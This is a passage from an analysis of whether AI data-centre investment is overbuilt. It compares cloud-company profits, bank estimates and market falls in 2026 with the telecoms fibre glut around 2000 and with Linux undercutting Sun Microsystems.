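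Wood also doubts the cloud companies' profits. In the year to June 2026, the combined profit of the four largest grew by $222 billion, while the line in their accounts that includes gains on stakes in private companies grew by $224 billion. All of the profit growth could therefore have come from rising valuations of AI developers such as Anthropic, which buy computing from these cloud companies. Such gains can disappear quickly. Alphabet's reported profit fell from a record $112.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $26.2 billion in the third, when its investments lost $8.7 billion.

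### The reply from full data centres

The argument that AI is not overbuilt rests on what customers are buying now. Google's cloud business had revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier, and an operating profit of $11.1 billion. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, grew 48 per cent, compared with 43 per cent a quarter earlier. According to 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026), Goldman's analysts argue that spending in 2023–2025 has earned good returns, sometimes better than expected, and that computing is still scarce enough to sell for much more than they assume it will in the long run.

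The gap between current prices and Goldman's assumption leaves room for error. To earn 15 per cent, the six companies need about $11.6 billion a year for each gigawatt of computing capacity. Morgan Stanley, whose estimates Zhao compares with Goldman's, expects owners to get $22.9 billion by renting out the chips. If both banks' assumptions are right, rents could fall by nearly half before the return dropped below 15 per cent. But the reply would be much weaker if a large amount of capacity arrived at once in 2027 or 2028.

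Jefferies' own figures point to a shortage. It estimated that builders brought 8.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity into service in 2025, against demand for 21.1 gigawatts, according to BTW's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*. Customers who fear a shortage often ask several suppliers for the same capacity, so the real gap was probably smaller. Shortages of electricity, equipment and skilled workers limit how quickly builders can overbuild, however much money they have.

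Goldman is confident mainly because customers have already signed contracts worth $1.69 trillion with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together need about $1 trillion of revenue in 2028–2030. But if OpenAI and Anthropic owe half of the $1.69 trillion, as they do in Wood's larger total, only about $845 billion comes from everyone else. The three companies would then need at least some of the two developers' money, in addition to new orders, to reach Goldman's target.

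A similar objection applies to the growth in cloud revenue. Jefferies estimates that the two developers provided about 45 per cent of Google's cloud platform revenue and 25 per cent of Azure's in the second quarter of 2026. Google and Microsoft own stakes in these customers, so some of the revenue could be their own investment coming back. The objection is weaker now than it was in early 2025, at least for Anthropic, whose customers were by the third quarter of 2026 paying it considerably more than it spent on computing.

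Current figures therefore give little support to the claim that companies have already built too much, but they are much less useful for judging the data centres now under construction.

### What happened to telecoms companies around 2000

Telecoms companies laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre in the late 1990s, expecting internet traffic to grow extremely fast. Their mistake is the best-known example of overinvestment in a technology that worked.

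A fibre's capacity depends on the equipment at its ends. In 1996, the best systems on sale sent 16 colours of light through one fibre, each carrying 2.5 gigabits a second, or 40 gigabits in all. By 2001, manufacturers offered 160 colours at 10 gigabits each, for a total of 1,600. A company could therefore multiply a fibre's capacity by 40 in five years without digging a new trench.

Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated that internet traffic was roughly doubling every year, or growing 32-fold in five years. With better optics alone, the fibres already in use could have carried all of it. But many people in the industry believed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, a claim that came largely from the telecoms company WorldCom. At that rate, traffic would have grown more than 12-fold a year and over 300,000-fold in five years.

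By 2002, less than 5 per cent of the long-distance fibre in the United States was carrying traffic, and the price of capacity had collapsed. That percentage somewhat exaggerates the waste, because most of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench, and it made sense to put in spare strands at the same time. But many of the companies had borrowed heavily. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and WorldCom followed in July after an accounting fraud. Internet traffic kept growing throughout, but investors still lost money because capacity had grown faster and prices had fallen too far.

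Efficient AI models let companies do more work with chips they already own, much as better optics let telecoms companies carry more data over fibre they had already laid. If such improvements come faster than demand grows, the cloud companies could end up with too much capacity, as the telecoms companies did. At present the reverse seems to be true, since Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. But the telecoms companies also had growth figures that looked convincing, and token counts come mostly from companies that sell AI.

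Idle fibre was common before the telecoms crash, whereas cloud companies in 2026 still report more demand than they can serve. An AI glut would also be more expensive to wait out. Spare fibre costs little and stays useful for decades, while computing equipment makes up about 70 per cent of the cost of an AI data centre, on Goldman's figures, and loses most of its value within a few years. After the telecoms crash, new companies bought fibre cheaply and built businesses on it. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University doubts that cheap three-year-old AI chips would help newcomers as much, because the largest companies could still afford the latest ones. A glut of chips should end sooner, though, because old chips go out of use.

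### How Linux undercut Sun Microsystems

Sun Microsystems is a closer precedent for what free models could do to companies that sell closed ones. In the 1990s Sun sold powerful servers with its own SPARC processors and Solaris operating system. Internet companies bought many of them, and Sun's revenue reached $18.3 billion in the year to June 2001.

Linux, a free operating system that anyone could copy and change, did much the same work as Solaris. It also ran on ordinary Intel servers, which several manufacturers sold at low margins. A company could replace one expensive Sun machine with a number of cheap ones, and Google built its search engine on cheap computers running Linux. Customers who no longer needed Solaris had much less reason to buy Sun's hardware.

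Sun's revenue fell by almost a third in the following year, to $12.5 billion. Linux can't explain most of such a sudden fall. Many of Sun's customers were internet start-ups that had gone bankrupt, and their nearly new servers were for sale second-hand. The effect of Linux is clearer later, when companies were buying more servers than in 2000 but Sun's revenue stayed below $14 billion. Sun made Solaris free in 2005, too late to win back many customers. Oracle bought the company in 2010 for $7.4 billion, a small fraction of its peak value.

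Sun's shareholders had also paid too much. The shares cost over $60 in 2000, about ten times Sun's yearly revenue per share. Scott McNealy, who ran the company, later pointed out that to pay investors back in ten years at that price, Sun would have had to give them all of its revenue and have no costs or taxes. Sun was overvalued, and it also lost its profits to others. It is a weak example of overbuilding, because the world went on to use far more servers.

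Closed AI developers are roughly where Sun was, and companies that host open-weight models are like the makers of cheap servers. Nvidia could also end up like Sun if open-weight models ran equally well on other companies' cheaper chips. But Linux was nine years old when Sun's sales peaked, because customers first needed suppliers to support it and programmers who knew how to use it. If open-weight models take as long to replace closed ones, their effect will show up more in years of disappointing revenue than in one day's share prices.

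### Falls that no model release caused

AI shares also fell sharply in late 2026 without a new open-weight model. Nvidia's shares fell 14 per cent on 20 November, the day Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining potential accounting issues at the company. If Nvidia had been worth more than $4.2 trillion the day before, it lost more market value than on the day of the DeepSeek fall. By the close, the S&P 500 was 10 per cent below its record. An SEC investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and questions about past accounts are different from doubts about future demand. The accounting questions would matter to the debate on overbuilding if Nvidia turned out to have overstated its sales, which are among the main evidence for strong demand.

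The fall on 4 December is more relevant. The evening before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, hardly more than in September, because demand from businesses and consumers was growing more slowly. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, writes that OpenAI had expected nearly 20 per cent more. International Business Times' *Stocks Plummet as OpenAI and Nvidia Drag the Market* (2026) puts revenue 20 per cent below target, which implies a slightly higher target of about $62.5 billion. On the same day, the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts.

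The table compares the four falls:

| Date | Main news | Nvidia, in per cent | What the news put in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's low training cost and popular app | −17 | How many chips AI needs |
| 16–17 July 2026 | Kimi K3, amid other bad news | −4.6 | What model developers can charge |
| 20 November 2026 | Report on the SEC's investigation | −14 | Nvidia's accounts |
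| 4 December 2026 | OpenAI's revenue and Nvidia's late filing | almost −8 | Whether a major customer can pay for its computing |

Nvidia's late filing cannot easily explain the whole fall in December, because AMD and Broadcom lost about as much as Nvidia. Companies that rent out AI chips fell the most. CoreWeave, which has OpenAI as a customer, fell 12 per cent, and its competitors Nebius and Iren fell 11 per cent each. Investors' fear that developers could not pay for all the computing they had ordered would explain these losses. Other economic news was also bad. The United States had lost jobs in November, although economists had expected a gain of 86,000.

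Anthropic, which had listed its shares in November, rose 4 per cent on the same day. If investors had concluded that demand for AI in general was failing, its shares should have fallen too. Anthropic seems instead to have gained from the difficulties of OpenAI, another closed developer. Investors may have thought that OpenAI was losing customers to Anthropic, or that its trouble raising money would make it a weaker competitor.

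In June and July 2026, South Korea's main share index lost about 44 per cent in 40 days, the year's worst fall in a market that depends on AI. The fall had no single trigger, and happened as investors came to doubt that AI spending would pay off soon and that demand for memory chips would last. Much of the loss came before Kimi K3 was released.
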